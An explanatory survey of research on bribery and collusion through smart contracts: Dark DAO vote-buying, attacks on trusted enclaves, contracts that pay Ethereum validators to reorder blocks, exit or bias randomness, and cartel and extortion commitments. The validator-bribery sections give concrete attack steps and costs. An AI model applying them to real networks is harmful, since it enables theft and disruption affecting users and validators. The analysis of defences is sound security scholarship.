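A DAO could accept votes only from addresses whose owners have proved that their keys are free of hidden conditions. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues designed such proofs in *Complete Knowledge* (2023) and built a working system in which a smart contract checks them.

An ordinary signature shows only that someone could get the key to sign, which the owner of an encumbered wallet can also do. A proof of complete knowledge shows that the whole key has been, or could have been, exposed outside the enclave. A single exposure lets the owner copy the key. No policy can then stop her from signing a conflicting vote, so a Dark DAO can no longer guarantee her vote to a buyer. A voter therefore needs only one proof for each key.

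Kelkar and colleagues offer two methods. One uses an enclave to confirm that the owner had access to the key. The other requires the owner to use the key in a calculation that only specialised cryptocurrency-mining chips can finish in time. These chips have no protected area in which to hide the key.

The proofs are a burden on honest voters. According to an appendix to *Liquefaction*, each proof uses about 1.5 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. At the October 2023 prices in the earlier paper, that would have cost about $40, nearly 30 times the fee for transferring a DAO token. Many small holders would rather not vote than pay that much. The 2023 paper predicted that phones would make the proofs less burdensome once Ethereum could cheaply check the type of signature that phones produce.

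A DAO that demanded proof of complete knowledge could also weaken its voters' security. Careful users often keep a key in a device that never reveals it, and they would probably have to expose that key. Groups that divide a key so that no member can act alone might be unable to give a proof. Smart contracts don't have private keys, so the rule would stop a CarbonVote-style contract from voting, but it would also stop honest organisations that hold their tokens in a contract.

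Even then, the proofs would be of limited use if votes were public. A buyer could wait for Snapshot to publish the votes and have a secret contract pay everyone who chose his side. He could no longer be certain of controlling the votes in advance, but he could still hide the sellers' names. The proofs are more useful alongside a system like MACI, because they ensure that a voter can replace her key and deceive the buyer.

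### If the enclave fails

Austgen and colleagues assume in both papers that the enclave works perfectly. Security researchers showed in 2025 that this assumption is risky, using physical attacks that included Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. An attacker who can open a computer connects inexpensive equipment between its processor and memory, and can then read or alter data that the enclave is supposed to protect. Some of the attacks also exposed keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can falsely claim that a program is running inside an enclave while running it where he can see everything.

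The expectation in 2018 that such attacks would become much more expensive has therefore not held up well, at least for attackers with access to the machine. Who has that access depends on the design. In the original proposal, the wallet runs on the seller's own computer, so she could extract her key, take the bribe and vote the other way. Hardly anyone would do this for a few dollars, but the owner of millions of tokens might.

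On a blockchain like Sapphire, the operators own the machines, so a seller can't easily tamper with them. But a dishonest operator who broke the enclaves might be able to copy the keys of many wallets and take everything in them. Bounded scope would then fail, and the seller would have risked all her tokens for a small bribe. At the Arbitrum committee election's price of about 0.15% of the tokens' value, a seller who cares only about her average return should refuse if she thinks her chance of losing the tokens is above about 1 in 650.

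A break could also expose old deals, because anyone who had saved a Dark DAO's encrypted records might be able to read them years later if the keys leaked. A seller who worries about prosecution or her reputation therefore has to trust the hardware long after the vote.

Enclaves can still be useful to a briber, because the 2025 attacks need physical access and considerable skill, and an operator caught using them would probably lose his business. A briber could also avoid special hardware by using secure multiparty computation, in which several computers each hold part of a key and sign together without assembling the whole key. Austgen and colleagues considered this less practical than enclaves, and it works only if the people running the computers don't conspire.

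The attacks also weaken one of the defences. Someone who can forge attestations can also forge a proof of complete knowledge that relies on an enclave, so an encumbered key would pass the test. The method based on mining chips doesn't have this problem.

### Whether anyone has used one

The published work describes prototypes and the demonstration with a soulbound token. As of 2026 there seems to be no confirmed case of a Dark DAO buying votes in a real election. This is weaker evidence that none has done so than it would be for an open market, because a small Dark DAO that worked properly would leave few traces, and one that never reached its threshold might leave none. A large one would be harder to hide, since its organisers would have to advertise to thousands of strangers, some of whom would talk.

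Buyers may also have had little reason to hide, since the Arbitrum DAO did not ban vote-buying even after someone openly bought votes in its committee election. If DAOs started to punish it, a secret market would become more attractive.

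## Paying validators to break a blockchain's own rules

Every contract described so far relies on a blockchain to record payments and votes faithfully, but the blockchain itself also depends on votes. On Ethereum, validators vote every 12 seconds on which block of transactions comes next, and someone who buys enough of these votes can remove a transaction that everyone thought had gone through.

To become a validator, a person deposits 32 ETH and runs software that votes for her. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch. In each slot, one randomly chosen validator may propose a block. A committee of about 35,000 validators, 1/32 of the total, then votes on which block is the latest, so each validator votes once an epoch. If the chain splits into two branches, the branch with more votes wins, and a new block that arrives on time temporarily gets extra weight equal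 to the votes of 40% of a committee. Validators earn small rewards for prompt, correct votes. A validator who signs conflicting votes can lose some of her deposit, which is called slashing. Blocks normally become final after about 13 minutes, and reversing one after that would expose validators with at least a third of the stake to slashing.

### From miners to validators

Bitcoin has miners instead of validators. Miners compete to solve computing puzzles, and the winner adds the next block. Ethereum worked much the same way until 2022. Joseph Bonneau published the first peer-reviewed study of bribing miners, *Why Buy When You Can Rent?*, in 2016. One of his ideas was to leave money on the briber's branch that any miner who extended the branch could collect.

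The next step was to have a contract guarantee the payment. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. *Smart Contracts Make Bitcoin Mining Pools Vulnerable* (Velner, Teutsch and Luu, 2017) presents a contract that pays pool members to withhold solutions from the pool's operator. The miners don't need to trust the attacker's intentions or ability to pay.

McCorry, Hicks and Meiklejohn (2018), in *Smart contracts for bribing miners*, added three contracts with wider aims:

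- CensorshipCon took advantage of the rewards Ethereum then paid for "uncles", valid blocks that had missed out on a place in the main chain. These rewards covered part of the cost of bribing miners.
- HistoryRevisionCon paid miners to reverse transactions. According to Bentham's Gaze's *Smart Contracts and Bribes* (2018), an overview of the research, it was the first attack of this kind in which briber and miners didn't have to trust each other.
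- GoldfingerCon paid miners in one cryptocurrency to make another less useful, for example in Ether for sabotaging Bitcoin.

According to a comparison in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, by Bence Soóki-Tóth and colleagues, none of the three compensated miners if the attack failed, so a miner who backed the losing branch could have wasted computing power. Contracts also have trouble checking what miners do with their machines. Validators are easier to check because they act by signing messages.

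### How a signature releases the money

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues designed and tested three contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators. Each holds the payment in escrow until the validator proves that she did what was asked. The fees are small, as these figures at July 2025 prices show:

| Contract | What it pays for | Proof | Set up | Make an offer | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PayToAttest | Voting for the briber's choice of block | Signed votes | $4.87 | $2.18 | $1.52 |
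| PayToExit | Ceasing to be a validator | Proof of membership and a signed exit message | $5.21 | $1.36 | $1.58 |
| PayToBias | Publishing or withholding a block | Records of the neighbouring blocks | $7.84 | $0.57 | $0.83 |

A signature is good proof because only the holder of a private key can produce it, while anyone can check it against the matching public key. In PayToAttest, the briber also wants to buy the signature itself, because a signed message is a vote. The threat of slashing protects the briber from being cheated, since a validator who sells a vote and then signs another for the honest block has signed conflicting votes and could lose far more than the bribe.

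The contract can check thousands of votes at once because Ethereum uses BLS signatures, which anyone can multiply together into a single signature. The contract compares the result with the product of the signers' public keys, which the briber supplies in advance. If everyone signed the same message, the check takes the same work for 10,000 signers as for ten.

Until May 2025, the message each validator signed to vote included its committee number, so validators in different committees signed different messages even when they voted for the same block. A contract can check fewer than 275 different messages in one block. An upgrade that month moved the committee number out of the signed message, which made it practical for a contract to check votes, and so pay for them, in bulk.

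However, with this shortcut, a single refusal leaves the other validators unpaid, because the briber has to name them all in advance and the combined signature is valid only if every one of them signs. The briber would therefore do better to make separate offers to companies that each run thousands of validators. Offers to individuals would be pointless, because the fee for claiming a bribe is $1.52 and a single vote is worth a few cents at most.

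### Buying votes for a rival block

Suppose an honest validator publishes a block that contains a very profitable trade. A briber who is due to propose the next two blocks wants to erase that block and take the trade himself. He can use PayToAttest as follows:

1. When the honest block appears, he pays validators in that slot's committee to ignore it and vote for the block before it.
2. In the second slot, he publishes a rival block that builds on the earlier one, and pays the new committee to vote for it. Honest validators go on voting for the honest block.
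3. At the start of the third slot, he publishes another block on top of his own. It brings the 40% bonus for arriving on time. If his branch is now ahead, the honest validators switch to it, and the honest block drops out of the record.

Let a be the briber's share of all the stake, and b the share of everyone else's stake that takes bribes. The attack works if

2(1 − a)(1 − b) ≤ 0.4 + a + (1 − a)b

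The left side is the vote for the honest block over two slots, measured in committees. The right side is the bonus, the briber's own votes and the votes he bought, all for the second slot. The votes he bought in the first slot went to a block that both branches share, so buying them doesn't put him ahead, but it does keep them from the honest branch.

If the briber owns 20% of the stake and validators holding half of the remaining stake take bribes, the honest branch has 0.8 and the briber's has 1.0, so he wins. If validators holding only 30% of the remaining stake take bribes, the honest branch has 1.12 and the briber's has 0.84, so he loses.

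Rearranging the condition shows that the briber and the bribed validators together need about 53% of all the stake. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues stress that the briber doesn't need to hold a majority himself, as long as he can bribe enough validators to reach one. A briber with 20% of the stake would have to bribe validators holding about 42% of the rest.

The briber also needs two turns in a row. With 20% of the stake, he gets both of any two given slots 4% of the time, which would still give him about 230 opportunities a day. In another version of the attack, he needs a turn on each side of the honest block. He prepares a block in secret before the honest one appears, then publishes it with a second block afterwards. By the paper's formula, he and the bribed validators then need only a little over 20% of the stake between them. But he has to start before he knows whether the honest block is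 worth erasing.

### What the votes would cost

The paper estimates the total bribe at less than 0.09 ETH, or about $334, for every combination of a and b that succeeds. This is much less than proposers typically make from choosing and ordering the transactions in a block, so the attack could easily pay for itself. By comparison, Ethereum validators' deposits were worth about $115 billion in total.

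The estimate uses network data from April 2025 and assumes that the share b of validators will accept anything slightly above the normal reward for one vote. The formula covers only one committee, but the briber buys votes in two slots, so the cost could be about twice as high. It could also be lower, because a validator who backs the losing side in a short split can still earn 74% of her maximum reward and may accept less. The bribe is tiny in either case, and the harder part is finding enough validators who will take it.

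Hardly any validators would consider a bribe of a few cents, especially with only seconds to reply. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues therefore propose a standard format for bribery contracts, so that validators' software could find and accept high enough offers automatically. Traders already use bots to find profitable transactions. But a validator's operator would have to install such software deliberately, which seems a bigger step than not refusing a few cents.

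The bribed validators also risk not being paid. In the paper's example, the briber's blocks contain the offers and payments. If his branch loses, the payments disappear with it, unless someone resubmits them in time.

The attack can do only limited damage, because it reverses a block that isn't yet final. A shop that waits about 13 minutes before handing over the goods is safe. The main victims would be traders whose transactions the briber removed or reordered, and the honest proposer who lost her block. They could lose far more than the $334 he spent.

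### Paying validators to leave

The PayToExit contract pays validators to leave Ethereum. To collect, a validator proves that she was on Ethereum's list of depositors and submits a signed exit message. The contract checks that it hasn't already paid her. Nobody could write such a contract for miners, because a program can't verify that a miner has permanently shut down his machines.

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues give the example of Lido, the largest staking operator, which held about 23.9% of the stake. For Lido's share to reach a third without adding stake, about 318,000 other validators would have to leave. With more than a third, Lido could stop new blocks from becoming final, because that requires votes from two-thirds of the stake.

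The paper gives the number of active validators as 123,611, which can't be right because 318,000 would have to leave. The 318,000 exits match a total of 1,123,611, so the first digit seems to be missing.

The proposed bribe is 9.23 ETH per validator, or about $41,000 at the September 2025 price. This is roughly what a validator would earn by staying for nine years, with future earnings discounted by 8% a year. Paying it to 318,000 validators would cost about 2.9 million ETH, or $13 billion.

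This is an upper estimate because it gives every validator the same payment. Rewards rise as validators leave, so the last to leave need the largest bribe. The first to leave would accept about 7.5 ETH, according to the paper's reward formula. A contract that raised its offer gradually could reduce the total to about 2.6 million ETH.

The briber would also earn higher rewards on his own stake, but the present value of these over the nine years would be only about 470,000 ETH. The paper estimates that he would therefore need a profit of more than 250,000 ETH a year from outside the protocol. He might, for example, want to disrupt Ethereum or attract the withdrawn deposits to a lending service he runs.

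The whole calculation assumes a leader-follower game, in which the briber offers a bribe and validators then decide whether to leave. It includes the rewards a validator gives up but not what she could earn by lending the 32 ETH she gets back, so it may overstate the bribe she needs. It also leaves out newcomers. Once 318,000 validators had left, rewards for each remaining validator would be about 24% higher, which would encourage other people to join. Newcomers would have time to see what was happening because departing validators have to queue.

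A more serious problem is that the briber needs the validator to stay away, but PayToExit can only prove that she left. She can collect the bribe and sign up again from a new address. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest paying her in instalments for as long as the withdrawn money stays where it is, but they have not built this version. Even then, she could leave that money in place and use other funds to become a validator again.

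### Auctioning influence over the next proposers

Ethereum chooses block proposers using RANDAO, a random number to which each proposer contributes. A proposer's contribution comes from her signature on the current epoch number. Only one signature is valid, so she can't pick a more convenient one. But she can withhold her block, which leaves her contribution out.

A validator with the last slot in an epoch can work out both possible values of the random number that determines who proposes blocks two epochs later, and choose between them. With the last k slots, she has 2ᵏ options.

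PayToBias lets her sell this choice. She reveals her contribution early so that other validators can see who would benefit from each result and bid for her to publish or withhold. Suppose the bids total 0.2 ETH for publishing and 0.5 ETH for withholding. If losing her block would cost her 0.1 ETH, she earns 0.4 ETH by withholding and 0.2 ETH by publishing, so she withholds.

She proves it with the records of the blocks on either side of her slot. If their timestamps are more than 12 seconds apart, nobody published a block in between. The detailed code handles one slot, but the design allows for more.

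Bids for the same result go into one pot, so a validator who expects others to pay for the result she wants has a reason to bid less. This could keep prices low, but validators who lose their turns would still earn less than their stake entitles them to, even if they didn't know about the auction.

### Why validators might refuse

There seems to be no confirmed case of validators taking bribes through contracts like these. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues published working code but report no attack that used it. An attack through an open contract would be hard to miss because it would leave a public record of the validators' identities and payments. Private payments are harder to detect, and zero-knowledge proofs or a Dark DAO could hide a contract's participants. Still, if reversing a block costs only a few hundred dollars, the lack of known cases needs an explanation.

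Validators' long-term stake is probably part of the reason. At the July 2025 price, a deposit of 32 ETH was worth about $119,000. If an attack lowered the price by just 1%, each validator would lose nearly $1,200, thousands of times more than the bribe. But a small validator, like a small token holder, can't prevent that loss by refusing the bribe. And if reversing a single block doesn't lower the price, there may be no loss.

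Large operators have more reason to refuse, because their decision can affect the result. If one with 24% of the stake refused, the briber would need about 70% of the remaining stake, including his own. Many operators also manage other people's deposits and could lose customers if they were caught taking a bribe.

*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, by Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, shows that the effect of a bribe depends heavily on the condition for payment. If the briber pays only after a successful attack, a validator who expects everyone else to be honest gains nothing by accepting, so universal honesty is stable. If the briber pays for the act whether or not the attack succeeds, that validator can take the money without doing any harm, so universal honesty is no longer stable. PayToAttest is closer to the second arrangement because it pays for signatures.

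The attack could still fail. Validators might accept the bribe until one more acceptance would make the attack succeed. The rest would then refuse, because they would lose more from the fall in the price of their coins than they would gain from the bribe. But in a 12-second slot, a validator can hardly know whether her acceptance would be the deciding one.

### When penalties help

The most direct counter-incentive is to take away a bribed validator's deposit. Karakostas and colleagues show that honesty becomes stable if every validator's penalty is at least as large as their bribe. Denying offenders newly issued coins works similarly and requires no deposit, but it dilutes the holdings of users who don't take part in validation.

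In January 2024, Ethereum validators' deposits were worth $64.6 billion. An attack that made validators sign two conflicting versions of the record would expose at least a third of this, about $21.5 billion, to slashing. A briber would have to compensate the validators for that loss, so slashing is a strong defence against this attack.

But slashing requires proof of misconduct, and Soóki-Tóth and colleagues designed their contracts to avoid slashable acts. A validator who votes for an old block may have received the new one late. A missing block could result from a lost connection, and every validator has the right to leave. Penalties harsh enough to deter these acts would also punish validators who had done nothing wrong.

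Even where slashing applies, it may not deter bribery if the attack is severe. Suppose a validator's deposit is worth $96,000, and a successful attack would cut the coin's price by 90%. A briber offers her $10,000, paid in dollars. If she expects everyone else to be honest, she refuses, because slashing would cost her $96,000. If she expects everyone else to accept, her deposit will soon be worth only $9,600, so she does better by taking the $10,000. Everyone refusing and everyone accepting are both stable outcomes, and the more damaging the attack, the less the briber has to pay to sustain the second.

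This result assumes that the bribe keeps its value. The 2025 contracts pay in Ether, so a crash in its price would reduce the value of both the bribe and the deposit. A briber could avoid this by paying in another currency, but would then need another way to connect the payment to the vote.

### Changing the protocol

Higher rewards for honest voting are a poor defence against the cheapest of the three attacks. Doubling them would only raise the cost of the bribe from $334 to $668, and Ethereum would probably have to issue more coins to fund the increase, which would reduce the value of everyone's holdings.

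Targeted changes look more promising. A briber using PayToAttest needs several slots to build a rival branch, and would not have enough time if blocks became final almost as soon as validators proposed them, as they would under one proposal for Ethereum. Similarly, PayToBias would not work if Ethereum used a source of random numbers that nobody could influence.

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest discouraging exits by making validators wait much longer for their deposits, and expect this to make PayToExit impractical. But at their own 8% discount rate, waiting a year for 32 ETH costs a validator only about 2.4 ETH. If a briber can afford 9.23 ETH per validator, they might also be able to afford the 11.6 ETH needed to cover the delay. Honest validators would face the same wait, which might deter some people from becoming validators.

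### Paying colluders to inform on each other

Another defence is to reward participants who expose a corrupt deal. Even if nobody informs, people could be put off joining by the fear that somebody might. However, the colluders can use a contract to punish informers.

In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study this contest in groups whose members could profit by misusing their powers together. For example, each member might hold part of a secret key, and they might agree to use it too early. Every member puts down a deposit. If one submits cryptographic proof of the collusion, all the members lose their deposits, and the informer gets a reward from that money.

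Suppose ten members each deposit 1, and all ten have to take part for the collusion to work. An informer can collect up to 10 and loses her own deposit of 1, so she can gain as much as 9. To stop her, the colluders can each lock money in a second contract, which destroys all of it if anyone informs. The contract doesn't need to identify the informer, so she loses her money even if she stays anonymous. If each colluder has locked up more than 9, an informer would lose more than she could gain.

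Kelkar and colleagues prove that no reward scheme can defeat every retaliation contract, because colluders can always lock up more money. But a scheme can make retaliation expensive. If the collusion needs t members and the protocol takes a deposit of D from each, their best scheme withstands retaliation deposits of up to roughly (t − 1)D per person, and they show that no scheme can do much better. If t is 100, each colluder would have to lock up about 99 times the protocol's deposit, which many couldn't afford.

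Retaliation deposits also have to stay locked for as long as someone could inform. Suppose a client secretly pays a service's operators to do something the service forbids. If he can report them at any time, they need to hold his deposit indefinitely. Kelkar and colleagues argue that this permanent cost would probably outweigh what he gained from the deal. The operators' own deposits are less of a burden, since the operators can treat that money as a cost of doing business.

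Keeping informers anonymous can still protect them from revenge outside the contract. *Breaking the Secret* (2026), a proposal for cooperating robots, does this by making the informer appear to face the same penalties as the robots she reports.

Informers would add little against the open contracts of 2025, which already show who claimed the bribes. They could be more useful against secret contracts, but Ethereum would first have to make taking bribes punishable. It would also need proof that nobody could use to frame an innocent validator. A signed vote wouldn't be enough, because votes are public. Somebody could set up a bribery contract for a block that honest validators were going to support anyway, then submit their signatures to make them look corrupt.

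## Cartels, extortion and the advantage of committing first

Colluders can bind each other without a briber by locking up deposits to punish informers. Economists have studied which deals people can sustain once they can bind themselves, and who gains from those deals, often without blockchains in mind.

### One bond with two uses

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, have no costs, and can each charge either 1 or 2. Buyers take 20 units in total at a price of 1 and 15 at a price of 2. They all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are the same. Each seller earns 10 if both charge 1, and 15 if both charge 2. If only one charges 2, that seller earns nothing and the other earns 20.

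Both sellers would like to agree on a price of 2, but each would then gain 5 by undercutting the other. No court would enforce the agreement, so each locks up a bond of 6 in a smart contract that destroys the bond of anyone who sells for less than 2. Undercutting now earns 20 − 6 = 14, less than the 15 from keeping to the agreement, so the cartel holds as long as each seller expects the other to comply. A seller who expects the other to cheat still does better by charging 1, which earns 10 − 6 = 4, than by keeping his price at 2 and selling nothing. A bond of more than 10 would also remove this incentive.

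Two farmers who share a drainage channel could face the same payoffs as two firms in a cartel. Each earns 15 if both clear their own stretch and 10 if neither does. If only one does the work, he earns nothing and the other earns 20. A bond of 6, forfeited by anyone who shirks, keeps the channel clear because it exceeds the 5 a farmer would gain by shirking while the other works. The same bond keeps the cartel's price high for the same reason.

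Unlike the farmers' deal, which costs nobody anything, the cartel harms its customers. When the price rises from 1 to 2, they pay 15 more in total for the units they still buy. They also lose 2.5 by giving up five units that were worth about 1.5 each to them and would have cost 1 each. The cartel's members therefore gain 10, while its customers lose 17.5.

A cartel's contract also needs accurate data on the prices sellers charged. A seller could record a sale at a price of 2 and refund 1 in cash, so the bond works best when the whole sale takes place on the blockchain.

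Sellers can sometimes get the same result without a bond. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues point out in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010) that a shop that promises to match any competitor's price has made a conditional commitment. If both sellers advertise a price of 2 and promise to match, a seller who drops to 1 takes no customers from the other and earns 10 instead of 15. Earlier economists had shown that such promises, which look to customers like a favour, can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, whatever the others do.

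### What a blockchain shows to a cartel

A cartel can also survive without a contract if its members expect to punish cheating later. In *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, Cong and He (2018) study how a blockchain affects such cartels. In their model, two established sellers keep prices high under the threat of a price war if either cheats. Buyers turn up only in some periods, and each seller sees only his own customers.

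A cartel member with no customers can't tell whether his rival has undercut him or no buyers came. He has to start a price war in either case, because otherwise his rival could cheat without being punished. Price wars therefore sometimes start when nobody has cheated, which makes the cartel less valuable and cheating more tempting. On a blockchain, sellers who help keep the records can tell whether buyers are present, even if they can't see each other's prices. They can then start a price war only when someone has cheated.

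Suppose the two sellers in the example expect buyers in half of all periods, and a price war lasts for ever. Cheating earns a seller an extra 5 now but costs him 5 in every later period in which buyers would have come and the cartel would still have existed. Without the blockchain, he expects only one such period before a period without buyers ends the cartel by accident, so he cheats if he cares even slightly less about the future than the present. With the blockchain, the cartel holds if he values each period at least two-thirds as much as the one before it.

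The sellers could go further and write the cartel into a contract. In Cong and He's example, the contract assigns all the customers in each period to the seller with the best product. If another seller serves any of them, the contract confiscates that seller's profit and pays it to the rest. This works however impatient the sellers are, but Cong and He think the authorities could easily detect and ban it. Tacit collusion worries them more because the sellers don't have to agree to anything.

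The same technology can also bring in competitors. Customers may refuse to pay an honest newcomer in advance because it has no reputation. A smart contract lets the newcomer charge only for goods that arrive, an offer that would earn a fraudster nothing. So a blockchain open to newcomers has opposing effects on prices. Cong and He prove that if sellers care enough about the future, every level of customer benefit that was possible before remains possible, and both better and worse outcomes become possible too. Their theorem doesn't establish which outcomes are likely.

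Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, examines the problem from the perspective of competition law. He distinguishes a "visibility effect", which helps colluders watch each other, from an "opacity effect", which hides them from outsiders. The two can coexist because a public blockchain shows that tokens changed hands but not why, or who was behind the addresses. Colluders can also keep the details on a separate system that only they can read. Schrepel also asks what will happen to leniency programmes, which reduce the penalty for a cartel member that confesses. A contract that destroyed everyone's bond after a confession would undermine these programmes, much as retaliation deposits undermine rewards for informers.

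*Antitrust Enforcement Needs an Upgrade to Combat Digital Tacit Collusion*, a post by the law firm Constantine Cannon, says that courts are already hearing claims about the misuse of blockchains, but that nobody knows how they will treat smart contracts. It adds that competition law has long struggled with collusion that involves no agreement. But a bond that two sellers have both signed is much closer to an ordinary cartel, and its code would be good evidence against them if investigators could identify them.

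Cong and He suggest giving regulators their own access to the records. They also propose that sellers should not keep the records of a blockchain they trade on, since keeping the records is how sellers learn whether buyers came. The drawback is that experienced sellers are often best able to check whether a delivery took place.

### Extortion in a prisoner's dilemma

In a cartel, the parties share the gain and outsiders pay for it. A player who commits first can also take most of the gain from the other party. The prisoner's dilemma shows how. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

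| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Leader defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without contracts, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. If the leader could commit to copying the follower's choice, the follower would cooperate and both would get 3. But the leader can get more by deploying a contract that makes him cooperate with probability 0.4 if she cooperates and always defect if she doesn't.

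If she cooperates, she gets 3 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.2. If she defects, she gets 1. So she cooperates, and the leader gets an average of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. She gets 0.2 more than she would without the contract, and he gets 3.2 more. Their total is 5.4, compared with 6 if both had cooperated. He could reduce her gain further by lowering the probability towards one in three, at which point she would gain nothing by cooperating.

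The leader's occasional defections waste 0.6, and a payment would make them unnecessary. He could commit to cooperating only if she cooperates and pays him 1.8. She would still end up with 1.2, while he would get 4.8, for a total of 6. Smart contracts can transfer money as easily as they can check a condition, so extortion through them can be as efficient as fair cooperation and still leave one player with a fifth of the total.

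Extortion fails if both players try it at once. Each contract makes its owner's cooperation conditional on the other player's, and neither player has promised to cooperate unconditionally, so both defect and get 1, as they would without contracts.

Suppose each player has to choose between this hard contract and a soft one, which accepts any offer worth more than 1 and cooperates fully with another soft contract. A player's own payoffs are then:

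| | Other is soft | Other is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 3 | 1.2 |
| Hard | 4.2 | 1 |

Each player wants to be hard if the other is soft, and soft if the other is hard. If they choose at the same time and neither has any reason to give way, the balanced outcome is for each to be hard six times out of seven. They then clash about 73% of the time and average less than 1.5 each, half of what two soft players would get. Either can avoid the clash by visibly committing first, so they race to commit.

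### Why the first contract has the advantage

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) provides a general model of such races. The model represents a game as a tree, where each branching point belongs to the player who moves there and each end point lists what every player receives. A contract cuts off some of its owner's branches. It must leave the owner at least one way forward, and if the owner can't distinguish two branching points, it must make the same cuts at both.

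To find the best contract, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach add a move at the top of the tree where the player chooses among all possible cuts, then apply backward induction to the enlarged tree. In their illustration, the follower can choose an outcome that gives the leader 1 and her −1. The leader has a move that would ruin them both, so he would not normally make it. He deploys a contract that commits him to that move unless she chooses the outcome he wants, and she gives in. The contract lets him extort the follower without producing any joint gain.

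When only one player has a contract, the game is equivalent to the one the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934, in which a dominant firm commits first and its rival responds. When both players have contracts, the first contract can depend on what the second contains, so the player who commits first can punish the other for the contract she deploys as well as for what she does.

Suppose the follower in the prisoner's dilemma protects herself with a contract that cooperates only with someone who always cooperates. If she deploys it first, the leader's best reply is to cooperate, and both get 3. If the leader commits first, he can commit to defecting against anyone who uses such a contract. She then gets 1 if she uses it and 1.2 if she doesn't. The player who commits first can therefore insist on either fairness or tribute, and has no reason in the model to choose fairness.

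Going first never hurts a player in this model, because they can always deploy an empty contract. On a real blockchain, whoever proposes the next block decides which of two waiting contracts comes first, so a player might be able to pay to go first.

The model makes strong assumptions. The game must be finite, players can't randomise, and no two outcomes can give a player the same payoff. Without randomising or side payments, the leader in the prisoner's dilemma can't get more than 3, because the follower will cooperate only if the leader promises to cooperate in return. Extortion in this game depends on being able to divide the gains finely.

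Everyone must also see the contracts and work out what follows from them. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for working this out when there are two contracts and no hidden moves. They prove that the problem with hidden moves or an unlimited number of contracts belongs to classes for which computer scientists don't expect to find a fast general method. People are therefore more likely to face simple threats than ingenious ones.

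### Free places at an auction

In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) apply this model to auctions for space on a blockchain. They call a commitment that changes the outcome of such an auction a "Stackelberg attack". In their attack, one bidder gets a place for almost nothing and forces most of the others into a lottery.

Suppose three bidders each want one of two identical places, which they value at 5, 8 and 12 respectively. Everyone knows these values, and winners pay what they bid. Normally the bidders with values of 8 and 12 each offer slightly more than 5, which is enough to outbid the third, so the seller receives about 10.

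Now the bidder with the highest value deploys a contract. If both others commit to bidding a tiny amount, he will bid twice that amount, take one place, and let them draw lots for the other. If either refuses, he will bid slightly more than 5 as usual. The bidder with a value of 5 would rather have an even chance of a free place than lose for certain. The bidder with a value of 8 would gain 3 in the normal auction, but an even chance of a free place is worth 4 to her. Both therefore accept, and the seller gets almost nothing.

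The weakest bidder can also lead the attack by making a threat he would not want to carry out. If anyone refuses, his contract will bid slightly more than 8 for a place worth only 5 to him. That would shut out the middle bidder and force the strongest to pay about 8, leaving her a gain of 4. She prefers the lottery, which is worth 6 to her, but she would have gained 7 if nobody could deploy contracts.

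| | Bidder with value 5 | Bidder with value 8 | Bidder with value 12 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal auction | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Strongest bidder leads | 2.5 | 4 | 12 | About 0 |
| Weakest bidder leads | 5 | 4 | 6 | About 0 |

When the strongest bidder leads, everyone benefits except the auctioneer. Landis and Schwartzbach make this claim without the condition in a section title, but their own three-bidder example includes an exception like the one in the last row. The attack also wastes value, because a lottery sometimes gives a place to someone who wants it less. The normal auction creates a total of 20 for bidders and seller, while the two attacks create 18.5 and 15.

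With more bidders, the leader has to deal with those who value a place so highly that they would rather pay than risk missing out. He can promise them free places too. Suppose 150 people are bidding for 100 places and he gives free places to the 40 with the highest values, including himself. The other 110 draw lots for 60 places. Someone in the lottery will accept this if she values a place at less than 2.2 times the normal price. The free places can also go to bidders who haven't noticed the attack and bid as usual.

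Landis and Schwartzbach seem too confident in claiming that the attack will almost certainly work if values are uniformly distributed and there are fewer than about 1.53 bidders per place. If the 150 bidders had values of exactly 1 to 150, the highest bidder left in the lottery would have a value of 110. She would expect to gain 60 whether she accepted the lottery or paid the normal price of 50. The same tie arises however many free places the leader offers, so small irregularities in the bidders' values decide whether she accepts. The leader might be able to choose a number that suits those irregularities, but Landis and Schwartzbach's proof fixes the proportion in advance.

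The attack also assumes that bidders know each other's values and don't mind risk. Bidders who do mind it would need a better offer. On Ethereum, bidders would have to coordinate within seconds, and would do so only when there are more transactions than places in a block. They would also still owe the base fee, which the network destroys, so the proposer would lose only the tips that users add to it.

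The seller is passive in these attacks, but he could set a minimum price. If he refused to accept less than 4.5 in the three-bidder auction, the middle bidder would reject the first attack and the strongest bidder would reject the second. To choose the minimum, however, he has to know roughly what the places are worth, and if he sets it too high, he may not sell them all.

### What conditional commitments can achieve

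These examples show that contracts can support very different outcomes. Kalai and colleagues proved how wide the range is for commitment devices, which could be contracts, agents or advertisements. Each player picks a device, which determines her action based on the device the other player picked.

A commitment device avoids circular promises if it responds to the other player's device rather than to her action. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues require every pair of devices to determine an action for each player. In their divorce example, a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights anyone else. If both sides hire flexible lawyers, they settle, and neither gains by switching to a tougher lawyer.

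The devices must also be voluntary, meaning that each player can still play the original game without committing herself and without revealing her choice to the other player's device. The theorem says that any two-player game with finitely many choices has a single set of voluntary devices that can produce the average payoffs of any outcome, or any lottery over outcomes, that gives each player on average at least what she could secure if the other player tried to minimize her payoff. Each such pair of average payoffs results from some Nash equilibrium in the choice of devices.

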